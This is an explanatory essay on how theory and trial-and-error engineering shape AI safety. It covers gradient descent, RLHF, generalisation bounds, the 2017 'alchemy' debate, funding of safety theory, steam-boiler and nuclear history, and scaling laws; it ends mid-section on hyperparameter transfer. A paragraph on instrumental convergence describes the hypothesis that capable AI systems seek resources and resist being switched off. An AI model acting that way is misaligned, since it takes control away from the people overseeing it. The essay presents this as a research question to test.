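# How theory and empirical engineering interact in making AI systems safe

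## What counts as theory and what counts as engineering in AI safety

AI safety research tries to prevent or reduce harms from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some of these harms already happen, such as biased decisions and dangerous advice. Others, such as people losing control of AI systems, could come from more capable systems that nobody has built yet. Researchers use both theory and empirical engineering. Theory means reasoning from mathematics or general principles about what a system will do. Empirical engineering means building a system, testing it and keeping what works, whether or not anyone can explain why it works.

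Modern AI comes mostly from empirical engineering. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a science of neural networks is emerging, but concedes that engineers found most of their training methods by trial and error and use little theory in their daily work.

### How engineers make a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. An input, such as text turned into numbers, passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its parameters, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function. The engineer chooses the architecture (the layout of the layers) and sets the parameters at random, so at first the output is noise.

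Training changes the parameters until the output is useful. The engineer collects training data, which for a language model is an enormous body of text, and picks a loss: a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. For a language model the usual loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that in fact came next. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 costs only 0.11. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps:

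θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old))

Here θ stands for all the parameters together, L is the loss, and ∇L is the gradient, a list of how steeply the loss rises as each parameter increases. The learning rate η sets the size of the step and is a hyperparameter, a setting the engineer chooses before training. For example, suppose a network has one parameter and its loss is (θ − 3)². At θ = 0 the slope is −6, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the parameter moves to 0.6 and the loss falls from 9 to 5.76. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, repeats this step many times on up to trillions of parameters.

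The result is a model that continues text. It does not reliably answer questions or refuse harmful requests, so developers train it further. They ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a second network, the reward model, to imitate those judgements. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula turns the scores into a prediction about people:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

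An answer that scores two points higher than another has an 88% chance of being preferred. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) explains that RLHF is appealing because, on complicated language tasks, people find it easier to judge an answer than to write a good one.

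Simon and colleagues stress that a researcher can record every parameter, intermediate value and gradient in a model, which is more than most sciences can do with their objects. They identify complexity as the obstacle to understanding a model. Engineers specify the architecture, the data, the loss and the update rule, but not the parameters, which determine what the model does with a particular question. Training produces the parameters through a very long series of small corrections that all depend on one another. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) add in *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of language-model theory, that large models show behaviour that smaller ones lacked, such as learning a new task from a few examples in the user's message. Experience with small models is therefore an incomplete guide to large ones.

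### Three kinds of theory

The word "theory" covers three rather different activities in this field, and they offer different sorts of assurance.

Predictive theory states a measurable result before anyone builds the system or runs the experiment. In deep learning it mostly concerns averages. Engineers normally estimate the gradient from a batch of training examples, and they had a rule of thumb that doubling both the batch size and the learning rate, while halving the number of steps, leaves the path of training nearly unchanged. Theorists derived this rule by treating training as a random process in continuous time. When they extended the reasoning to adaptive optimisers, which give each parameter its own step size, they found, as Simon and colleagues recount, that the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size. An engineer who quadruples the batch should therefore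 only double the rate, a prediction anyone can test. But such a theory describes training as a whole, and a model whose average loss matches the forecast exactly may still give one user in a million instructions for making a poison.

Proofs of worst-case guarantees aim to exclude that. A standard example from learning theory bounds the error that a trained system will make on new data:

true error ≤ training error + √[(ℓ ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

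Here n is the number of training examples, and ℓ is the number of bits needed to write the system down in a code fixed beforehand. The inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ for any data source, provided the new examples come from the same source as the training examples. With a million examples and δ at 1%, a rule that takes 10,000 bits to write down has a true error at most 6 percentage points above its training error. A network with ten million parameters of 16 bits each takes 160 million bits, and the formula allows a gap of over 700 percentage points, which guarantees nothing. Theorists have looked for ways around this problem. Gan and colleagues, for example, describe a bound for networks that learn several related tasks, which uses the length of a compressed joint description instead of the raw parameter count.

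Even a tight bound is no longer guaranteed to hold under distribution shift, when a system is used in situations that differ from those in which it was trained or tested. A guarantee against harm also needs a mathematical definition of harm, which is harder to write than a definition of error. USC Viterbi's *USC Engineers Offer Solutions to Stop Unsafe AI Behaviors* (2026) describes a university team whose goal is to develop guarantees against harmful behaviour before a system goes into use.

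Conceptual argument is reasoning about how a kind of system will tend to behave, without a numerical forecast. The best-known example is instrumental convergence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out at length in 2014. If a capable system pursues a goal over a long period, money, computing power and continued operation will usually help, whatever the goal is. Systems with very different goals will therefore tend to seek the same means, and may come into conflict with people who also want those means or who want to switch the system off. The argument doesn't establish how often this will happen or at what level of capability, and a critic can reject the premise that trained networks pursue long-range goals at all. Evaluators can still use it to list behaviours worth testing for.

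Testing requires instruments, which are tools or procedures that make a property of an AI system observable. One example is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. Another is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity to find out, for example, whether the network distinguishes true statements from false ones.

Theory and practice influence each other. Theory changes design when an engineer sets a learning rate by the square-root rule, or when researchers base a supervision method on an argument about what a weak judge can check, as the inventors of debate did in 2018. Observation changes theory too. Tests on examples kept out of training showed that networks with far more parameters than training examples do well on new data, which the bound above gives no reason to expect. The bound was still true, but too loose to be useful. As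 a result, according to Simon and colleagues, the subject has shifted from proving what is possible towards explaining and predicting what networks do.

### From hypothetical agents to real models

Early work on the safety of advanced AI was almost entirely theoretical, because no advanced systems existed to experiment on. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley used mathematics to study how an idealised agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, or keep its goals stable while rewriting its own code. MIRI called this work agent foundations. At Oxford, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute worked on the philosophical questions.

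AI safety research began to shift towards real systems around 2016. That year Dario Amodei and colleagues, several of them at Google and OpenAI, published a list of practical safety problems in machine learning, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini credit with setting the field's early technical agenda. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that they could train systems on people's comparisons of their behaviour, and OpenAI later applied the method to language models. Once models could follow instructions in ordinary language, researchers could look for deception or dangerous advice in an actual system, and their tests could show that an idea about such behaviour was wrong. The work moved towards the companies that owned the largest models, including Anthropic, and later to government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models.

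This brought safety researchers into a discipline that was already quarrelling about its own methods.

### The alchemy dispute of 2017

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted an award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for a paper he had written with Benjamin Recht ten years earlier. He said in his speech that machine learning had become alchemy. According to Hutson's *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*, he charged that researchers do not know why some algorithms work and others fail, and have no rigorous criteria for choosing one architecture over another. The audience gave him a 40-second ovation, according to Awesome Capital's *AI researchers allege that machine learning is alchemy* (2018). Synced (2017) reported that Yann LeCun of Facebook fought back against the speech.

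The speech was based on specific complaints. Engineers adjust their networks until gradient descent can train them, so an optimiser that lowers the training error faster can produce a network that does worse on new data. Batch normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers passing between layers, works extremely well, but Rahimi and Recht held that the field did not understand it. Just changing the order in which a computer adds up numbers could lead training to a very different solution. Recht (2017), in *An Addendum to Alchemy*, later accepted a colleague's finding that one of the failures shown in the talk came from a software bug, which rounded a setting of 0.999 up to 1 and caused divisions by zero.

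In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that engineering has nearly always come before theory, and gave as examples the telescope, which preceded optics, the aeroplane, which preceded aerodynamics, and the steam engine. Theorists, he said, prefer to study simple things and take up a complicated one only when it has proved practically important. He also thought the complaint was dangerous, because the field had already neglected neural networks for over ten years. They worked well but came with no proof that training would converge, so researchers favoured methods that had one. LeCun compared choosing a method because one can prove theorems about it to looking for lost car keys under the street light.

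The two sides disagreed less than the word "alchemy" suggested. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods are important and speed the field up. He wrote that mathematics for its own sake would not help, and that he wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that would teach newcomers what experts knew by intuition. Recht explained that by rigour he and Rahimi mainly meant better experiments, controlled like those physicists run, instead of competing for benchmark scores. He added that they did not want to slow invention down.

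So LeCun's warning about provable methods has a real historical basis, but his opponents did not hold the position he was warning against. His list of inventions does support the claim that building before understanding is normal. It doesn't show how much harm can occur before understanding arrives, because every invention on it eventually worked. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a Windows on Theory post by a teacher of cryptography, gives a less comfortable precedent from that field. It also compares cryptography to alchemy in the period before Claude Shannon, and before Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, gave it a theory. Ciphers from that period tended to look secure until somebody broke them.

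### Renewed support for theory

Theoretical work on AI safety began to attract much larger sums from about 2024. That year, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) announced Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme. In July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared that with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, had spent on similar technical work in the previous year. Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) lists grants of up to £1 million per project and £5 million in computing credits. OpenAI added $7.5 million in February 2026, bringing the total above £27 million. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent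 AI alignment research fund*, the company wanted to support conceptual and theoretical ideas that would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped scaling.

Not all of that money goes to theory, since the Alignment Project also pays for experiments. Other bodies are more single-minded:

- The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley, looks for mathematics that would let people know in advance what an AI system will do. It has eight employees, according to Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, a retelling of a New York Times report. Its head is Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describes the work as a backup plan in case today's methods fail completely.
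- The Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) dates from September 2026. Its founders are Jacob Tsimerman, who had won the Fields Medal that summer, and Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley. Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, reports that it intends to put numbers on the risks of AI. It has $10 million to start with and is hiring dozens of theorists, according to Jackson, in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*.
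- MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, runs a theory track on the ground that experiments alone may not solve the hardest problems.

Mike Winer, who left physics for ARC in 2024, personally estimates a chance of about 1% that its team will contribute decisively to keeping AI under human control, according to Newmoney's *AI*. He thinks that is enough to justify the effort. Experiment is still the usual way of working. OpenAI opened a fellowship for outside safety researchers in April 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026), the company said it preferred empirically grounded work and asked each fellow for a substantial output such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset.

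Neither camp has a shared paradigm, meaning agreed questions, methods and standards of success. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini find no consensus even on which projects count as AI safety. Some researchers limit the term to work on catastrophic risks from future systems, while others treat the field as a branch of safety engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count any work that aims to reduce harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy. Gan and colleagues find the theory of language models scattered across isolated sub-topics. The organisers of a mathematical programme on AI safety at the University of Sydney in November 2025 observed that many mathematicians want to contribute but cannot find a way to do so.

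In October 2026 the physicists Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo published a formula that predicts when a chatbot's answers will turn from acceptable to harmful. They derived it from a single attention head, one of the many small units a language model uses to weigh earlier words. The formula gave the right outcome in 18 of 19 cases across seven open models, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Simple Math Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Will Go Rogue*. Johnson defends the method because it has worked in physics, where one representative atom can explain a whole material. In Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*, Wei Xing, an AI lecturer at the University of Sheffield, compared it to explaining a car by studying one spark plug. Nineteen cases are too few to settle whether a single attention head can explain a chatbot's behavior, and the field has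 no agreed test for settling it.

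## Steam boilers and the cost of building before understanding

The steam engine was one of LeCun's examples of an invention that came before its theory. Its early history gives some idea of the harm such a delay can cause. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who works on the safety of complex systems, told that history in a 1994 article comparing steam engines with software. IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* reprinted the article in 2021.

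### Watt's refusal

The engines that James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton sold in the late eighteenth century used steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch (psi). Higher pressure would have made them more powerful and cheaper to run. Watt refused to use it because he thought the danger of explosion was unacceptable.

Watt's patent expired in 1800. Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England soon designed high-pressure engines. Watt campaigned against them, and Trevithick complained that Boulton and Watt were misrepresenting an explosion of one of his engines in newspapers and private letters. The campaign slowed the adoption of the new engines in England but could not stop it. Customers wanted more power, and other engineers, many of them untrained, were willing to take the risk that Watt had declined.

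Boiler explosions were especially bad on American rivers. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* dates the first explosion on an American steamboat to June 1816, when scalding water from the *Washington*'s boiler hit the crew during a trial run. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848 killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) cites a later recount that found 2,221 deaths in roughly the same period.

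Leveson argues that boilers exploded because engineers' knowledge grew unevenly. They quickly learned how steam acts in the cylinder and how strong the engine's materials were, but they knew little about how pressure built up inside a boiler or how corrosion affected it.

A boiler under pressure holds water well above its normal boiling point, and only the pressure keeps most of it liquid. Edward Marten, chief engineer of a British boiler insurance company, explained in an 1866 paper that when the shell first tears, the pressure on the water drops and the whole body of water gives off steam, which continues the destruction (*Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*). *Steam*, a book on boilers, quotes an estimate that a cubic foot of water at 60 to 70 psi has about the energy of a pound of gunpowder.

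### Why valves and plugs did not stop the explosions

Engineers added two safety devices to boilers. One was the safety valve, a weighted lid that lifts and releases steam when the pressure gets too high. The other was the fusible plug, a piece of soft metal in the boiler wall meant to melt and open a hole when the boiler gets too hot. Manufacturers publicised both, but the number of explosions kept rising.

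Part of the trouble was that operators had reasons to disable the safety devices. Releasing steam through a valve reduced the engine's power, so they could get more work done by holding the valve shut. Designers had assumed, as Leveson puts it in the IEEE PSES article, that owners and operators would be rational, conscientious and capable, but many operators had little training. Greed was not the only motive. Bernhardt points out that a boat without enough power in a swift current could hit the shore or another boat, so an engineer who disabled a valve might think he was protecting his passengers.

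The other part was physical. A safety valve responds to pressure, but a weakened boiler can burst at its ordinary working pressure. The stress that tries to split a cylindrical boiler along its length is roughly

stress = pressure × radius / wall thickness

In a boiler four feet across with walls a quarter of an inch thick, steam at 150 psi puts a stress of 14,400 psi on the metal. If corrosion eats away half the thickness, the stress doubles to 28,800 psi, but the safety valve stays closed because the steam pressure has not changed.

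Marten listed 1,046 boiler explosions, mostly from the nineteenth century, which had killed 4,076 people in total. He could assign a cause to 649 of the explosions.

| Cause assigned | Explosions | Share of the 649 |
|---|---|---|
| Worn-out or corroded boiler | 145 | 22% |
| Excess pressure, from wedged or overweighted valves or other carelessness | 137 | 21% |
| Faulty construction or neglected repairs | 125 | 19% |
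| Collapse of internal tubes, usually too weak | 119 | 18% |
| Low water, mineral deposits or bad setting over the fire | 114 | 18% |
| Outside causes such as lightning | 9 | 1% |

Marten warned that many of the assigned causes were probably wrong. Even so, excess pressure accounts for only about a fifth of the explained cases, so a perfect valve that nobody tampered with would probably not have prevented most of the others.

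Experiments in the 1830s uncovered a fault in fusible plugs, and the plugs remained unreliable for decades. Farm Collector quotes the Scottish engineer William Rankine, who wrote that engineers no longer had much confidence in them because they had failed completely in various explosions.

### What the Franklin Institute found

In 1830, some engineers believed that boilers exploded because hydrogen formed inside them and ignited. Others blamed electricity. According to the popular "flash" theory, the metal became red hot when the water ran low, and fresh water touching it turned to steam with explosive force.

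The Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for mechanics and inventors, set up a committee to investigate. It had no money for experiments, so it planned to send out questionnaires. Samuel Ingham, the Secretary of the Treasury, read about the work in a newspaper and offered to pay. Alexander Dallas Bache, a scientist on the committee, drew up a list of experiments that he thought would cost about $1,500. According to Invention & Technology, the federal government had never before advanced money for private research.

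One group built two experimental boilers: a glass cylinder 14 inches long and an iron one three feet long inside a brick furnace. A second group built a machine to measure the strength of iron, steel and copper at high temperatures. Leveson describes the work as a six-year study. The Institute reported on explosions in 1836 and on materials in 1837.

The experimenters tested the flash theory by adding water to an overheated boiler. The more water they added, the further the pressure fell. They also burst boilers in an abandoned quarry. A boiler exploded violently even when they fed in steam gradually, although steamboat men on the western rivers believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could cause an explosion. They found that steam pressure could force some of the ingredients out of the alloy in the fusible plugs, leaving metal with a different composition that might not melt at the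 intended temperature.

The gauge cocks that engineers used to judge the water level were unreliable too. These were small taps at different heights on the boiler, and engineers watched whether water or steam came out. A contributor to a gCaptain forum thread, *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, quotes the historian John Burke, who wrote that the taps did not show the true level and that a glass tube was much more reliable if kept free of sediment. Another contributor explains that hot water under high pressure flashes into steam as it leaves the tap, so only an experienced operator can tell the two apart. The error mattered because the water in a western steamboat boiler typically stood only an inch above the hot flues, the pipes that carried the fire's gases through the boiler.

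These tests used small boilers, so the results might not have carried over to large ones. Marten's much larger collection of real accidents supports the Institute's conclusion about sudden pressure. He found that pressure usually rose gradually to the bursting point, if it rose at all. But good evidence did not always persuade people. In 1866 a jury in Leicester still blamed an explosion on gases from decomposed steam, when the cause appears to have been a manhole that weakened the shell.

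The laboratory's remedy was less successful than its diagnosis. Bache proposed putting the fusible alloy inside a tube, where the heat could reach it but the pressure could not. The inventor Cadwallader Evans built a "safety guard" using this design, and by 1855 the Treasury had installed it on hundreds of steamboats. Steamboat engineers called the guards intolerable nuisances and resented losing control of their machinery. Bernhardt says the device apparently did not work well, and it was gone by the early 1860s.

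A simpler approach was to stop looking for one hidden cause and make boilers much stronger than needed. William Redfield, a steamboat agent, favoured this, along with employing qualified engineers. Scientific American's *Safety Plates for Steam Boilers* gives a similar rule, that a boiler should never carry more than a third of the pressure it can stand. Such a margin protects against causes nobody has identified yet, provided they do not weaken the boiler by more than the margin.

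### What the law changed

Congress did little with the Institute's reports at first. In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati with more than 300 people aboard, of whom 117 survived. Within months Congress passed a law that required inspections but gave inspectors almost no power to stop a boat that failed one.

After further disasters, an act of 1852 created a Steamboat Inspection Service, required new safety equipment and procedures, and limited boiler pressure to 150 psi. Leveson credits the act with correcting the problems with steamboat boilers and reducing accidents. But according to Bernhardt, boats on the western rivers usually ran at 175 to 200 psi, and after 1852 inspectors were content if they could hold them to 170. The same recount that lowered the death toll suggested that regulation was perhaps only a contributing factor, since the basic safety practices were settled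 by 1850 and users of a technology learn over time.

The law did not cover locomotives or factory boilers, and those went on exploding. Britain enforced high standards in the later nineteenth century. In 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States. The United States had about twice the population, so its death rate was more than ten times as high. These figures are not adjusted for how many boilers each country had or how hard it worked them, so they cannot measure the effect of standards exactly. But a gap that large is difficult to explain if standards made no difference. By then both countries had the scientific knowledge, and Britain had done more to make owners apply it.

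### Whether the science came first

The French engineer Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824, when steam engines were already in wide use. He asked how much work an engine could get from a given quantity of heat. Norton (2021), in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*, explains that Carnot found an upper limit which depends only on the temperatures at which heat enters and leaves the engine. The choice of fluid makes no difference. In modern notation the limit is

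maximum efficiency = 1 − T(cold) / T(hot)

where both temperatures count from absolute zero. Steam at 10 psi above atmospheric pressure has a temperature of about 115°C, and at 150 psi about 186°C. If the engine discharges its heat at 40°C, the limits are 19% and 32%. The formula thus explains why high pressure was so attractive, several decades after Evans and Trevithick had begun to use it.

Engineers largely ignored Carnot until about 1850. *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam*, an essay on the history of the engine, describes the improvements of those years as trial and error. It also gives an example of harm done by a false theory. Arthur Woolf greatly overestimated how far steam expands, believing that at 20 psi it would reach 20 times its volume before its pressure fell to that of the atmosphere. He therefore made one cylinder of his two-cylinder engine far too small,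 and when the engine failed he looked for a leak that didn't exist. Sound theory began to improve engines in the 1850s, when Rankine taught it to engineers in Glasgow. One of them, John Elder, built a two-cylinder ship's engine that burned 25% less coal than an equivalent single-cylinder engine.

The evidence so far supports LeCun, but Watt had some scientific understanding of heat. As an instrument maker at the University of Glasgow in the 1760s, he experimented with heat and discussed it with the chemist Joseph Black. Black had discovered latent heat, the heat that water absorbs as it boils without getting any hotter. Turning boiling water into steam takes more than five times as much heat as bringing the same water from freezing to boiling, so wasting steam wastes a lot of fuel. Thomas Newcomen's existing engine wasted a lot of steam because cold water cooled the cylinder on every stroke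 and fresh steam had to warm it again. Watt kept the cylinder hot by condensing the steam in a separate vessel. The University of Houston's *Mysterious Heat* calls this his greatest steam-engine invention and presents him as the one inventor who took a scientific interest in heat.

How much Black's discovery contributed is debatable. Watt wrote late in life that it had not suggested the condenser to him, although Black's way of reasoning and experimenting had helped. The most defensible reading is that careful measurement and some of the right concepts came before the engine's most important improvement, but a general theory came after the engine. Carnot's theory was also partly wrong, since he thought that as much heat left an engine as entered it.

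Black's and Carnot's work concerned how to get more out of heat, and it didn't supply the knowledge needed for safety. Preventing explosions required understanding corrosion, riveted plates and water gauges, but an engineer could build and sell a powerful engine without that understanding.

### Two nuclear cases in which theory came first

On 2 December 1942 Enrico Fermi and his colleagues started the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium under the stands of a sports field at the University of Chicago. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons, which can split others. The average number of new splittings that each splitting causes is called k. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

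The reaction could be controlled because about 0.65% of the neutrons appear some seconds after the nucleus splits, as physicists had discovered in 1939. The Chicago team let k rise to about 1.0006. If all the neutrons had appeared at once, each generation would have lasted roughly a thousandth of a second, and the reaction would have nearly tripled in under two seconds. The late neutrons raise the average generation to about a twelfth of a second, so the same growth took about two minutes, which left plenty of time to push in a control rod. Had k gone above about 1.0065, the reaction could have grown from the immediate neutrons alone.

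Fermi combined calculation with measurement. His team measured the neutrons as the pile grew, layer by layer, and used the trend to predict the layer at which k would reach 1. On the day of the experiment, they withdrew the last rod in steps, and Fermi compared each reading with what he expected before ordering the next step. The pile behaved as predicted and ran at about half a watt.

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield equivalent to about 6 million tons of TNT and got 15 million. They had counted on the lithium-6 in the fuel to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that takes part in fusion, and had treated the lithium-7 as practically inert. But the fast neutrons in the explosion also split lithium-7, producing more tritium and leaving a neutron free to cause further reactions.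 Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, whose radio operator died that September.

The designers of Bravo had an advanced predictive theory and experience from earlier nuclear tests. They left out a reaction, and more precise calculations with the same list of reactions would not have revealed the mistake. Fermi could also have left something out, but he could approach the dangerous region slowly and stop if a reading surprised him. A bomb gives no intermediate readings, so the full-scale explosion was the first test of the assumption about lithium-7.

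### When people could learn from accidents

Engineers did eventually make boilers much safer by studying explosions. They could do so because of four conditions, which need not hold for AI.

Nobody could overlook an exploding steamboat, and newspapers and inquests recorded the damage. The causes of boiler explosions were harder to identify, which is why Marten could not classify 397 of his cases.

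Boiler explosions were also local. A burst boiler killed people on the boat and nearby, and sometimes set off the boilers beside it. Marten knew of as many as five exploding at once. But an explosion did not damage boilers in other towns, so engineers could change the next design while most of the existing boilers kept running. By contrast, fallout from the Bravo nuclear test harmed people about a hundred miles away.

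Boiler explosions killed many steamboat passengers, but society could survive them. The historian Louis Hunter, whom Bernhardt quotes, thought the deaths from steamboat accidents were not excessive given what the boats did for the American West, though one can dispute that judgement. Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), observes that losses grow with the destructive power of what engineers build, so engineers need to put more effort into preventing the first accident as well as learning from those that happen.

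Finally, investigators could examine the failures. An explosion left fragments, and the Franklin Institute could reproduce one cheaply in a quarry. Marten wanted engineers to use accident reports as lawyers use precedents. Getting this information took some effort. Before Ingham found the Institute, he had hired other investigators, but steamboat owners refused to help them, arguing that explosions were none of the government's business. Marten complained that British boiler associations published reports without the place names that would have identified the explosions. Even under these fairly favourable conditions, 36 years passed between the explosion on the *Washington* and the act of 1852.

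## Predicting a large model from small ones

Developers of language models make forecasts much like the one Fermi made as his pile grew. A frontier model costs so much that they can usually train it only once, so they first train a series of much smaller models, fit a curve to the results and extrapolate to the large one. They use scaling laws to forecast the large model's loss in this way. In hyperparameter transfer, they use small models to find the settings for the large one.

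### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size, its data or the computation spent on training it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When data was plentiful, the loss closely followed

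L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Data and computation gave similar curves with slightly different exponents. The shape of the network hardly mattered: the ratio of width to depth could change by a factor of 40 with only a small effect on the loss.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should spend extra computation mostly on bigger models. With ten times the computation, the model should be about 5.5 times as large and the training text only 1.8 times as long. Developers did roughly that. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but all three trained on about 300 billion tokens.

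This advice turned out to be wrong. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. They traced part of the earlier error to the learning rate, which engineers normally lower gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their models. A run scheduled for 130 billion tokens still has a high learning rate after 20 billion, so its loss is higher at that point than if the run had been planned to end there. Many of the earlier models were also very small, and the trend bends slightly as models grow.

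Hoffmann and colleagues described the loss with this formula:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the penalty for having a finite model, and the third is the penalty for finite data and training. A and B set the size of these penalties, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

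Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a fixed budget forces a choice between a larger model and more text. Gopher and Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their conclusion, used roughly the same budget. The formula gives (with small differences from rounding):

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
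| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |

A loss of 1.993 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 13.6%, and 1.937 means 14.4%. The difference in probability is small, but Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher. It had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, which made it much cheaper to run.

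The prediction was right, although some of the constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours and positions of dots in a published graph, fitted the formula again, and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. It also gave an error range so narrow that, they estimate, justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

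The original constants imply that Chinchilla was too large and was trained on too little text. At the best split of the compute budget, making the model 1% larger lowers the loss by as much as adding 1% more text, so α times the size penalty equals β times the data penalty. For Chinchilla, the original constants give 0.028 for the first product and 0.046 for the second, which means more text would have helped more than a larger model. They imply a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Chinchilla had 20. The new constants give 0.028 for both products. Hoffmann and colleagues had still picked a good ratio because they also used two other methods, which estimated the best model size directly from the training runs, without the faulty fit.

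With the new constants, the predicted losses of Gopher and Chinchilla are 2.000 and 1.974, so the predicted advantage shrinks by more than half. A scaling law can therefore rank two designs correctly while getting the size of the difference wrong. A good fit inside the tested range also doesn't guarantee accurate predictions outside it. *Skaling* (2026), which proposes a revised formula, tests the Hoffmann form on another collection of runs. It reports that the Hoffmann form's error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it, even though the fit looked nearly perfect.

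The GPT-4 technical report, published in March 2023, described a bolder forecast. OpenAI's engineers predicted the model's final loss, L, with the formula L = aC^b + c, where C is the training computation and c is the loss that no amount of computation would remove. They fitted the formula to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. They made the forecast shortly after the main run began, without using its partial results, and the final loss was very close to it. OpenAI did not publish the model's size or training computation, so outsiders cannot repeat the check.

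Developers no longer treat 20 tokens per parameter as a target. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the ratio of 20 is best only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects millions of people to use a model will pay more for training to get a small model that is cheap to run.

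### Tuning a small model in place of a large one

A scaling law assumes that engineers have chosen good hyperparameters for every model, including the largest. Finding them normally takes many trial runs. The learning rate that works best for a narrow network is usually wrong for a wide one, which has more neurons in each layer.

A very simple network shows why. It has one input x, a layer of n neurons and one output. The first layer multiplies the input by weights u₁ to uₙ, and the second multiplies the results by weights v₁ to vₙ and adds them up:

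output = (v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + … + vₙuₙ) x

The u and v weights usually start as random numbers, with sizes of about 1 for u and 1/√n for v. Their products have random signs and mostly cancel, so the output starts at a reasonable size whatever the width.

One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 adds g·uᵢ to each weight vᵢ, where g is a number that depends on the network's error. The output therefore changes by g(u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ²)x. Squares are never negative, so they don't cancel, and their sum is about n. The step therefore moves the output by about 100gx in a network 100 neurons wide and by about 10,000gx in one 10,000 wide.

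Dividing every learning rate by n stops the explosion, but the u weights then hardly move in a wide network. Theorists call this the lazy regime. The output improves through many tiny adjustments, while the hidden neurons respond to the input almost as they did at the random start. Such a network does not learn the new internal features that most tasks require.

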